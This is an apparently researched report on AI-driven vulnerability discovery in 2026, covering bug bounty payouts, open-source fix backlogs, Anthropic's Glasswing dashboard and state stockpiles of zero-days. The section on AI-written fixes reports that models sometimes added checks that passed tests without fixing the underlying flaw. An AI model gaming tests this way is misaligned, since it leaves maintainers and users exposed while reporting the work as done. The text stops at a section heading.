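If ten researchers each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw with a $1,000 bounty, and only the first to find it is paid, each can expect to earn about $65. If one of them gets a tool that raises their chance to 30%, that person's expected income triples to about $195. If all ten get the tool, each can expect only $97. If the tool also attracts twenty newcomers who use it equally well, the figure falls to $33, half of what it was before anyone had the tool. If the vendor finds half of such flaws first with its own model, that figure would halve again.

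The numbers are invented, but the example shows how early users of AI can do very well while the average researcher later earns less. Competition matters less in a huge program where two people rarely find the same flaw.

*we built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) describes the results two early adopters got from an AI agent that finds software flaws. Thacker is a full-time bounty hunter who has submitted more than 1,400 flaws, and JD is a cardiologist who hunts for bugs outside work. Their agent produced 126 reports in the first half of 2026. Vendors accepted or were still considering 77, closed 35 as duplicates and dismissed 14. Even if all 77 prove valid, nearly a third of the real flaws earned nothing because someone else had reported them first. The largest bounty was $15,000.

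The agent needed skilled owners to filter its findings. About 80% were false at first, and a second agent that tried to disprove them only lowered this to about 60%. Vendors dismissed so few of the 126 reports that the two owners must have thrown out most of the false findings before submitting them.

Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress websites, pays for much smaller flaws. According to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose authors said they used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by April 2026. The number of reports had grown by 453% since October. Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they have no financial reason to lie about it, though some may hide it to avoid looking careless.

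Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (July 2026) reported that its programme had paid researchers $981,251 for 9,727 flaws over three years, or about $100 per flaw. It also announced that the company's AI system, PRISM, had become its top finder, with 88 published flaws in 30 days. That spring, the company's founder had written that AI would not replace human researchers in the near term. Wordfence still pays human researchers, but they now compete with its AI system.

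### More money, shared among more people

Microsoft publishes enough bounty data to compare two years. The first column comes from Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* (2025) and the second from Abdullahi's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (2026). The averages are calculated from their totals.

| Microsoft's bounties | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Change |
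|---|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $17 million | Just over $20 million | +18% |
| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 | +72% |
| Researchers | 344 | 562 | +63% |
| Reports per researcher | 4.3 | 4.5 | +5% |
| Average payment per report | $11,600 | $7,900 | −32% |
| Average payment per researcher | $49,400 | $35,600 | −28% |

Part of the fall in the average payment is unrelated to AI, because Microsoft widened its programme to cover more products. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes more than 300 extra reports and $800,000 in awards to this expansion. Without those reports and awards, the average payment per report would still have fallen by about a quarter.

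The nearly flat number of reports per researcher is weak evidence against the claim that AI makes researchers more productive, because newcomers with one report each would pull the average down even if established researchers were finding far more than before. The averages also can't show whether any particular person earned less.

Google also increased its payouts by more than 40% in 2025, to over $17 million for more than 700 researchers, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Both companies use such totals to attract researchers, so they have little reason to draw attention to a falling average.

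HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, received 76% more reports in the year to March 2026, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). The valid share stayed at 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, reviewers now had 176 to read, of which 44 were valid, up from 25, and 132 were invalid, up from 75.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, saw no strong reason to reject AI-generated reports altogether, and Dave Gerry of the rival platform Bugcrowd said AI would never replace "human creativity". Both companies would lose business if vendors stopped paying outside researchers. HackerOne's *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI* says that 77 of its researchers have earned more than $1 million each. That count covers the company's whole history, so it is weak evidence about how AI has affected researchers'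 income.

Early in 2026, *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* reported that mostly the same freelancers as before still topped the platforms' leaderboards, although companies had been entering AI agents for well over a year. This is better evidence that experts kept their standing, but it predates Mythos Preview.

### What happened at curl

The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program, ran a bug bounty for six years. It paid more than $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities (Alex, 2026, *7 CVEs, $96, and the Market That Stopped Paying*). Then chatbots made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a vulnerability, and the share of valid reports fell from more than one in six to less than one in twenty. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told Michigan Public (2026) that an AI might write 400 lines where a person would need 50. The small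 team had to spend time refuting each false report. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026.

By April the project was getting even more reports than in 2025, but "almost all the bad" ones had gone. Stenberg estimated that about one in ten described a vulnerability and that most of the others described real bugs. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were submitting guesses in the hope of being paid. But the models also improved a great deal in those months, so the rewards were not the only cause of the earlier bad reports.

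The Mythos scan in May found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which led Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), to call the publicity around the model an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". A community effort followed, and curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever in one update. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* rates four of them medium severity and 14 low. Other people had evidently found many vulnerabilities that the restricted model missed.

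Curl got its best results from outside researchers after it had stopped paying them, which suggests that their work is still useful but may be harder to earn money from. A famous project can offer public credit instead, which helps researchers looking for a job or a consulting contract, but a maker of ordinary accounting software probably couldn't attract many volunteers that way.

### Lower pay for ordinary flaws, higher prizes for hard ones

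Other open-source programmes followed. HackerOne paused payouts from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in widely used free software. The Node.js project relied on the fund and stopped paying for reports. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Even valid reports are worth less to a project that already has more than it can fix.

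In March Google objected to AI-generated submissions to its open-source bug bounty programme and demanded stronger proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Automated reports evidently kept increasing, and on 1 October Google suspended the programme because the "vast majority" of them were not valid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the programme covered a fairly narrow set of software and paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google plans an update in early 2027, and its other programmes remain open. Intel has also suspended a programme, which had paid up to $150,000, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026).

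The highest prizes, by contrast, rose. By early May Google had cut its payments for Chrome flaws but raised its top Android prize to $1.5 million, for an exploit that takes lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the owner. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the company now favours types of flaw that are harder for AI tools to find, and expects its total payouts to rise. In November OpenAI raised its maximum to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

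These changes favour a small number of elite researchers over the many who made a modest living from finding ordinary flaws. Rankings are starting to favour the elite too. Microsoft used to rank its top researchers by points, which also recognised work that earned no bounty. Since July it has ranked them by money earned, with a separate list of honourable mentions for everyone who submits a valid report. It announced the change in February (Microsoft, 2026). Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub also split its bounty in July, into a public and a private scheme. Private schemes usually admit people by invitation, so a newcomer has to earn a reputation elsewhere first.

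In June, Apple limited how many new reports each researcher can have open at once (Washenko, 2026, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*). Bynario, a seven-person company in Milan, says it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. Apple's system refused to take more reports from the company after it had submitted five in 2026. These details come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. One of the findings Bynario could not submit was a way to take complete control of a Mac.

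Apple replied that researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time. A cap per person is a reasonable defence against someone who submits hundreds of guesses, but it also restricts productive experts until Apple agrees to an exception. While they wait, they risk losing the bounty to someone else.

### Refusals, the law and the power to publish

Bug bounty programmes are asking for better proof, ideally a working exploit, and the prizes that grew in 2026 also tend to require complete exploits. The most widely available AI models often refuse to write exploits, and the access tiers that allow it are mostly closed to individuals. An independent researcher can build one by hand or use an open-weight model, but a vendor's own team may have access to a restricted model that does it in an afternoon.

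Testing live services also carries legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a bounty programme's terms give that authorisation for the systems they list. Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to improve security and avoids harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Portugal went further in December 2025 and added an exemption for such research to its cybercrime law.

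AI agents make it easier to break a bounty programme's terms by accident. In *Vulnpocalypse Now*, Parsons (2026), who helps run the bounty platform Intigriti, reports more AI-generated submissions about systems that a programme doesn't cover. An agent that tests such a system may leave its owner without legal protection, even if the owner wasn't supervising it. This matters for income because Thacker and JD found most of their serious flaws in live services that required them to log in. If a company closes its programme, researchers may lose their permission to test as well as the reward.

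Researchers can still publish their findings if vendors stop paying for them. Many programmes pay only if the finder keeps quiet until the vendor agrees to disclosure, so a vendor that stops paying also gives up some control over what researchers say. A finder who expects no money has less to lose by setting a 90-day disclosure deadline and keeping to it.

The threat to publish may carry less weight than it used to, however. When several people are likely to find the same flaw within weeks, the vendor has to fix it quickly whatever any one of them decides. Careful researchers also have reason to avoid publishing, because the details can help attackers. Bynario complained to a newspaper instead, and by the time the story appeared, Apple had contacted Bynario and was reviewing its findings. Experienced professionals with a dramatic exploit can get that kind of attention, but just over half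 of Bugcrowd's hunters are between 18 and 24, according to IT Brew, and few of them could expect coverage in the Financial Times.

### Are researchers selling to brokers instead?

A researcher whose bounty disappears might sell to a broker instead. The vendor would save money, but somebody else's stockpile of vulnerabilities would grow. There is little evidence so far that this is happening.

The two markets overlap little. Brokers pay for reliable exploits against phones, browsers and other valuable targets. They have little use for a $100 flaw in a website add-on, or for a bug in curl that nobody can exploit. Before the recent cuts, brokers were outbidding vendors for the exploits they did want. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone attack, while Apple's standard top prize, for exploits comparable to those of spyware firms, is $2 million. The vendors'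 largest prizes have since grown, which if anything makes reporting flaws to vendors more attractive to the people brokers most want to recruit.

Three of Bynario's founders used to work for Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software, so they presumably know that market well. The headline of TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) gives the value of their macOS exploit as $200,000, but they kept trying to report it to Apple. Bynario sells defensive software and has a reputation to build, so its choice may not be typical.

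Google's finding that spyware firms used more zero-days than state espionage groups in 2025 predates the cuts, so it can't be used to judge whether researchers have since turned to brokers. In Mosk's data, established specialists reported more flaws in other vendors' products after April, but researchers who sell flaws get no public credit, so those sales would not appear in the data. Because brokers are secretive, the lack of evidence for a move to them is only mildly reassuring.

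### Data that would settle the income dispute

Microsoft, Google and the bounty platforms already hold most of the data needed to show how AI is affecting researchers' income. They could publish the total and median earnings of the same group of researchers each year, and how often the vendor's own team, rather than another outsider, had already found the bug in a duplicate report. A survey would have to add what researchers spent on AI models and how many hours they worked. If established researchers' earnings after those costs rose through 2027, AI would be making them more productive and increasing their income. If their earnings fell while more and more of their reports duplicated bugs that vendors had already found themselves, vendors would be replacing them. If their earnings fell but other outsiders had found most of the duplicated bugs first, that would point to overcrowding.

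A move to brokers would be harder to detect. The best evidence would probably come from leaked purchase records or court cases that name the sellers, and from checking whether their sales followed cuts in the bounties they used to earn.

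## Who can repair the flaws that AI finds

AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and opinions differ on who benefits despite this backlog. People who want to search for flaws as widely as possible expect everyone to gain, because fixes to shared software reach all of its users. Others expect the gains to go mainly to organisations that can write and install fixes quickly, while slower ones become easier targets.

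### From suspected flaw to installed fix

The most detailed public record of repairs is the running count on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It covers the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself, but not the flaws that Glasswing's members find in their own products. In May, when Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 projects. By November, it had reported flaws to 680 projects.

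| Stage | Who does the work or pays for it | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | Anthropic, which runs the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed flaw | Mostly six security firms that Anthropic engages | At least 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Report to the project | Anthropic and the security firms | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fix | The project's maintainers, often volunteers | 97 | 629 |
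| Release of a new version | The maintainers | No separate count | No separate count |
| Installation | Users and their employers | No count | No count |

Confirming a flaw is slow because someone at a security firm has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws. About 28,000 others, three quarters of the total, were stuck at Anthropic, neither reviewed nor sent to a maintainer who could fix them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it lacks the people to check them.

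To save time, Anthropic sends some reports unchecked, often because maintainers ask for them. This leaves the checking to the maintainers. By November, Anthropic counted 3,225 unchecked reports out of 5,087, down from the nearly 5,000 unchecked reports it said in October that it had sent, a statement relayed in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated its own other findings and stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. At least a third of the unchecked reports seem to have been removed from the count for these reasons, so some maintainers probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

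Maintainers have to write the fixes. In May, some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. Most users also can't install a fix until it is included in a release. In February, Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that the developers of Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, had added a fix to their public code but had not released a new version since September 2025. Anyone, including attackers, could read the fix before ordinary users could install it as an update.

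### Why the counts of fixes disagree

On 9 November, VulnCheck called Glasswing's results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic had marked only 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries on 2 November, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 had not yet been reported, and the rest were duplicates or had been withdrawn.

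However, some flaws that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed have been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard from the same day shows 629 fixes, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the 217 are only part of these. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may partly arise because the company updates the ledger in occasional large batches. Even 629 may be too low, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and Anthropic has to search their code for these fixes.

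The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November. Over the same two months, the dashboard's count of fixed flaws rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

Some of the remaining reports will never lead to a fix. The unchecked ones include false alarms, and curl's maintainers classed most of their first batch as ordinary bugs. Other reports describe real flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach them. Many maintainers were also still within the usual 90 days, because the number of ledger entries that Anthropic had reported more than doubled between September and November.

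VulnCheck's percentage is also misleading because it compares fixes with all suspected flaws, most of which no maintainer had heard of. As a share of the flaws Anthropic had reported, known fixes rose from 6% in May to 12% in November.

Even so, 12% is low, and the recent reports don't fully explain it. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some were duplicates or false alarms, but the true share without a fix is probably higher, because this is the most favourable assumption possible.

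Anthropic calls a ledger entry a duplicate when it describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own entries, so VulnCheck is also wrong to read the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. Delay does give other people time to find the flaws, but the better evidence for this is Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed when Anthropic reported them.

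In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic expected people to trust it. Outsiders will be able to use the ledger to check individual flaws once Anthropic publishes their details. They can't yet use it to see how quickly projects respond, because so many entries are still sealed.

### Why large vendors did not slow down

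Discovery does not seem to have overwhelmed everyone, since the large vendors in Glasswing took no longer than before to fix flaws, relative to other vendors. Mosk compared fix times for flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026 through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' finds to vendors. The programme records the date of each report and publishes an advisory once the vendor has released a fix. The estimate suggests that Glasswing firms became faster, though this could be chance, and it rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

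Before the launch, Glasswing firms weren't especially fast at fixing these flaws. They typically took about 110 days to fix one and fixed only 28% within 90 days.

Mosk also looked at Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package Linux and other free software and deliver updates to users. Their security teams had no access to Mythos Preview. For flaws in Glasswing firms' software, the median time from publication to their own fix stayed at one day. The share they fixed within 90 days may have fallen slightly, but Mosk can rule out a drop of more than about 11 percentage points.

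These results are compatible with a backlog because the vendor test covers only flaws that somebody has already fixed. If a team that can repair 100 flaws a month receives 500, and repairs 100 of them in 30 days each, its public record still shows an average of 30 days and omits the other 400. The Glasswing firms did much better than the team in this example, publishing about four times as many flaws as before. But they, Anthropic and other early users found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month alone, and Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month. Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to write fixes may be holding back the rest.

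The two sets of figures also cover different people. Microsoft can move paid engineers from new features to security, whereas a volunteer who maintains a library has no one else to help. The Linux distributions have an easier job than either, because they usually ship fixes that others have written.

In May, Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing a customer's own code, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had by then fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The businesses were using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

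In the same update, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws on Anthropic's list, so that average can't include the other 455.

### Organisations with old systems

A published fix doesn't help an organisation that can't install it. This is the central point of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an August 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone think most companies are nothing like the well-equipped ones that discussions of AI and security often assume, which could, for example, prove their software free of certain errors.

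Such a firm could reasonably neglect security as long as attackers had better targets. Suppose breaking into it takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and earns a criminal $3,000 on average, so an attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target even though its defences are no worse. Ptacek makes a similar point about scarce elite attention, but Murphy and Stone add that attackers will also have exploits ready sooner after a flaw becomes public, so a slow organisation that catches up with today's best defenders may still be too slow. Epoch AI's success in building Firefox exploits from published fixes supports this part of the argument.

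The number of flaws makes repair harder. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026 by 9 November, about 300 a day. Most don't affect a given organisation, but it still has to work out which ones do, and the Log4j case showed that even large organisations may not know what their software contains.

However, attackers exploit very few published flaws. In Mosk's data, which run from January 2024 to October 2026, they exploited about 1% of CVEs within three months of publication. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. A 1% rate would mean four or five, so the difference could easily be chance. Many of these flaws also have not been public for long.

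An organisation could safely postpone most of its updates if it knew in advance which flaws attackers would choose. A bank with a security team and a paid intelligence service can make a reasonable guess, but a clinic with one technician probably can't. Some of the clinic's equipment may also be too old to receive any fix.

Murphy and Stone's prediction of many more attacks is hard to test with these figures, which count exploited flaws rather than attacks. Attackers quickly exploited about as many flaws in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, but criminals can use a single flaw against ten organisations or ten thousand. If AI made it cheaper to attack small firms with flaws already in use, the number of victims could rise even if the number of exploited flaws did not.

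### AI-written fixes

The obvious response to the backlog is to have models write the fixes too. Many Glasswing members already do this, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI drafted a patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws in its $1.2 million run.

Fixes drafted by AI still need checking. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the reduced safeguards available to vetted users, could fix six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a fix as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that few fixes met this standard. The models often blocked one way to exploit the flaw but left others open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the underlying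 mistake.

The sample is only six flaws, all difficult, and both companies have released stronger models since. A routine flaw, such as a missing check, may be much easier to fix. Still, a bad fix can be worse than none, because the maintainers close the report and stop working on the flaw, while attackers can use the published change to find it.

Reviewing a fix takes someone who knows the program well, and such people are already the scarcest resource in the process. SecurityWeek reports that with Claude Security, a person has to approve each fix before a company deploys it. A large vendor can assign that job to the engineer who wrote the code. In a small open-source project, the reviewer is often the same volunteer who has to read the incoming reports, so a drafted fix still leaves that volunteer with much of the work.

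Exaggerated severity ratings waste more of a maintainer's time. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside security firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating in 88% of cases. Anthropic attributes the maintainers' different ratings to project-specific rules that the model doesn't see. Whoever is right, a maintainer can't use Claude's ratings alone to decide what to fix first.

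### Paying maintainers and holding vendors responsible

Popular projects were the first to receive floods of AI-generated reports, and they have the most people to deal with them. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers of smaller projects feared being next. Help also tends to reach the stronger projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the company designed its free scanning service for established, widely used projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since more reports would only hurt a project that is behind, but it leaves the weaker projects no better off.

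Money could help maintainers more if it paid for people's time. Anthropic donated $4 million at Glasswing's launch, but most of its other funding, including the $35 million for groups that help maintainers, has come as usage credits. Credits can pay for a model to sort reports or draft fixes, but they can't pay a maintainer to take a day off from another job. Divided equally among the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had made by November, the $4 million would come to less than $800 each, and maintainers also get reports from many other people. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process the reports they receive.

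Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, puts more of the blame on software companies. The abstract of her article, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, attributes the backlog to decades in which the industry put speed ahead of secure design. It calls for vendors, governments and infrastructure operators to coordinate installing fixes on a large scale, and for sustained investment in automated repair, but does not propose making vendors legally liable for flaws.

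Making vendors pay for repairs would suit commercial software, because the vendor earned money from the product and is usually the only one who can fix it. It would work badly for a volunteer project with no income, unless the companies that use its code in their own products shared the cost. It would not help with a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business. The 1Password results are also a reason to be careful with automated repair, at least when the flaw is complicated and no expert reviews the fix.

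Disclosure deadlines put some pressure on maintainers, but they can also hurt users. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator and to publish the flaw when the disclosure period ends. By November, maintainers had not responded to about 29% of Anthropic's reports. Publication may get a flaw fixed, or at least alert users to switch the program off, but users who miss the warning will be more exposed.

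### Following repairs to the end

Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by publishing, for the reports it sent each month, how many proved to be real flaws and what share of those had a released fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. It would need to give separate figures for volunteer projects and those with paid staff. If the volunteer projects' share caught up during 2027, the low numbers so far would look like a temporary backlog. If it stayed far behind, more discovery would mostly protect the users of well-staffed projects. Glasswing's members could publish the same figures for the 129,000 verified flaws that Anthropic attributes to the project.

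Data on whether users installed the fixes would matter even more, because neither Anthropic's dashboard nor Mosk's study includes it. Vendors whose products update over the internet can often see which versions their customers run. They could publish the share of machines that have a given fix after a month, broken down by customer size. Combined with a count of victims by size, this would show whether small organisations are getting safer along with everyone else or being attacked in place of better-defended targets.

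## Who learns of a flaw before it is fixed

Governments keep stockpiles of secret flaws for spying and sabotage. Some people expect AI to shrink these stockpiles, because many more people will find and report the same flaws. Others expect states to use the same models to find new flaws faster than they lose old ones. The outcome depends on how quickly other people find a secret flaw, how quickly vendors fix it, and the law, which in some places lets the government learn of a flaw before the public does.

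### Rules that put governments ahead of the public

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Who learns before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, 2017 charter | Federal agencies | An agency learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known | Other agencies, and the vendor if they decide to disclose |
| China's vulnerability regulations, September 2021 | Makers of network products | The maker learns of a flaw | The industry ministry, within two days |
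| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, September 2026 | Manufacturers that sell in the EU | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw | A national emergency-response team and ENISA, within 24 hours |

The American process covers only flaws that the government knows about. Its charter (United States Government, 2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A board from several agencies decides, and Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* describes its choice as telling the vendor or temporarily restricting the information. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, so an agency that wants to use many of these flaws also administers the decisions about them. Departments with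 more interest in defence, such as Commerce and Homeland Security, also have seats.

The government published the charter after a leak showed how a stockpile can hurt the country that owns it. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that a group called the Shadow Brokers released secret NSA attack tools. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used one of these tools.

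Outsiders still can't tell how often the board keeps a flaw secret. In its first public report on the process, the government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but it didn't say how many it kept. The process also dates from a time when flaws were scarce. The board meets about once a month, while OpenAI found 948 flaws in Linux in ten days. If an agency got similar results, officials could not weigh each flaw separately.

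China's regulations give the state notice of far more flaws. They also forbid sharing unpublished details of a flaw with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may still warn an American vendor, as Alibaba's engineer warned Apache about Log4j, but may not ask an American coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. The industry ministry later suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the Log4j flaw.

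The stated purpose of these reports is to help defenders, but the regulations do not ban intelligence agencies from using them. About 193 flaws a month became public in the products of Mosk's 267 Chinese firms after April. If the firms had known about all of them in advance and taken three months to fix each one, the ministry would have known of roughly 580 unfixed flaws at any time. Most would not stay useful for long, because the vendor would know about them too. The Chinese government therefore gets a steady supply of short-lived flaws, mostly in Chinese products, though people in other countries use many of those products.

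Under the European duty in Article 14, a manufacturer that finds a thousand flaws with AI must report only those that someone is exploiting. After the first warning, it must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other EU countries where the manufacturer sells the product, but can delay this for security reasons.

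Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and colleagues in which zero-days stayed unfixed for a median of nine days after someone detected an attack. European authorities might therefore know about a typical zero-day about eight days before it is fixed. Dozens of security specialists objected to a draft of the law in 2023, arguing that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies. The objection is weaker for flaws that attackers already have, and the first warning needs little technical detail. An intelligence agency could still learn about a flaw that only one rival had been using.

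The United States imposes no general reporting duty like China's, but it gets some early notice through agreements, such as the promises Anthropic made in June.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

A stockpiled flaw loses most of its value when someone else finds it and the vendor fixes it. Researchers call the independent discovery of a flaw someone already knows about "rediscovery". Two studies from 2017 measured how often it happens.

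*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year.

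If outsiders find a constant share r of a stockpile each year, and the owner adds nothing, a stockpile of 100 flaws shrinks to this number after t years:

$$S_t = 100\,(1-r)^t$$

If others independently find 5.7% of a stock of 100 secret flaws each year, about 75 remain secret after five years. At 15% to 20% a year, between 33 and 44 remain. If AI raised the rate to 50%, only about three would remain. The 50% rate is hypothetical, since nobody has repeated the studies behind the lower rates with today's models.

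The two estimates differ partly because the studies covered different flaws. People who keep exploits choose ones they expect to last, whereas a public bug tracker contains many flaws that are easy to find. Both studies also omit any flaw that another state has found and kept secret.

The estimates from Ablon and Bogart and from Herr and colleagues may be closer than they look. Ablon and Bogart put the average life of an exploit and its flaw at 6.9 years, much shorter than the roughly 17 years that a constant loss of 5.7% a year would imply. If flaws disappeared at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would leave about 48 of the 100 after five years, close to the upper end of the range from Herr and colleagues. Even before AI, a state that stopped looking for new flaws might have lost half its stockpile in five years.

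Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is now more common. Thacker and JD's reports included many duplicates, and Stenberg thinks others would soon have found what Anthropic found in curl. These examples mostly concern web services and one very closely examined program, so they may not apply to a phone exploit that took a specialist team months to build.

### When a stockpile grows

A state can also add new flaws. If it keeps k of them each year, its stockpile changes like this:

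$$S_{t+1} = (1-r)\,S_t + k$$

The stockpile grows when k is larger than rS, the number of flaws it loses each year. A state with 100 flaws has to find about six a year to replace its losses if the loss rate is 5.7%, and 50 a year if it is 50%. The table starts with 100 flaws in each case.

| Found by others each year | New flaws kept each year | Stockpile after five years | Long-run size |
|---|---|---|---|
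| 5.7% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 5.7% | 10 | 119 | 175 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 197 | 200 |

Suppose AI raises the annual loss rate from 5.7% to 50% and also lets a state find ten times as many flaws. The state's stockpile ends up slightly larger than without AI, at 200 flaws instead of 175, but it has to replace half of them every year. A state that bought a few exploits from a broker and can't replace them will soon have almost none left. AI may therefore weaken states that rely on old flaws and strengthen those that can pay to search constantly.

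The model is too optimistic about repairs because it assumes that a flaw leaves the stockpile as soon as someone else finds it. By November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If outsiders found half of a stockpile each year but vendors fixed only 12% of those flaws in that time, the state would lose about 6% of its usable flaws, almost the same as in the RAND study. Large vendors do better, and their phones and browsers are the targets spies value most. For neglected software, though, slow repair could cancel nearly all the effect of faster rediscovery.

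States can also choose more carefully which flaws to keep secret. An agency could search the affected program with publicly available models, disclose the flaws the models find and keep those they miss. It would then lose fewer exploits to rediscovery than the average rate suggests. This protection would last only until better models became available, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

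A state can refill its stockpile only while there are enough flaws left to find. When vendors fix flaws that no attacker has found, existing stockpiles don't shrink, but states have fewer flaws to find later. However, OpenAI's two searches of Linux gave no sign that large programs are running out of flaws, and programmers keep introducing new ones as they write new code.

### When a rumour is enough

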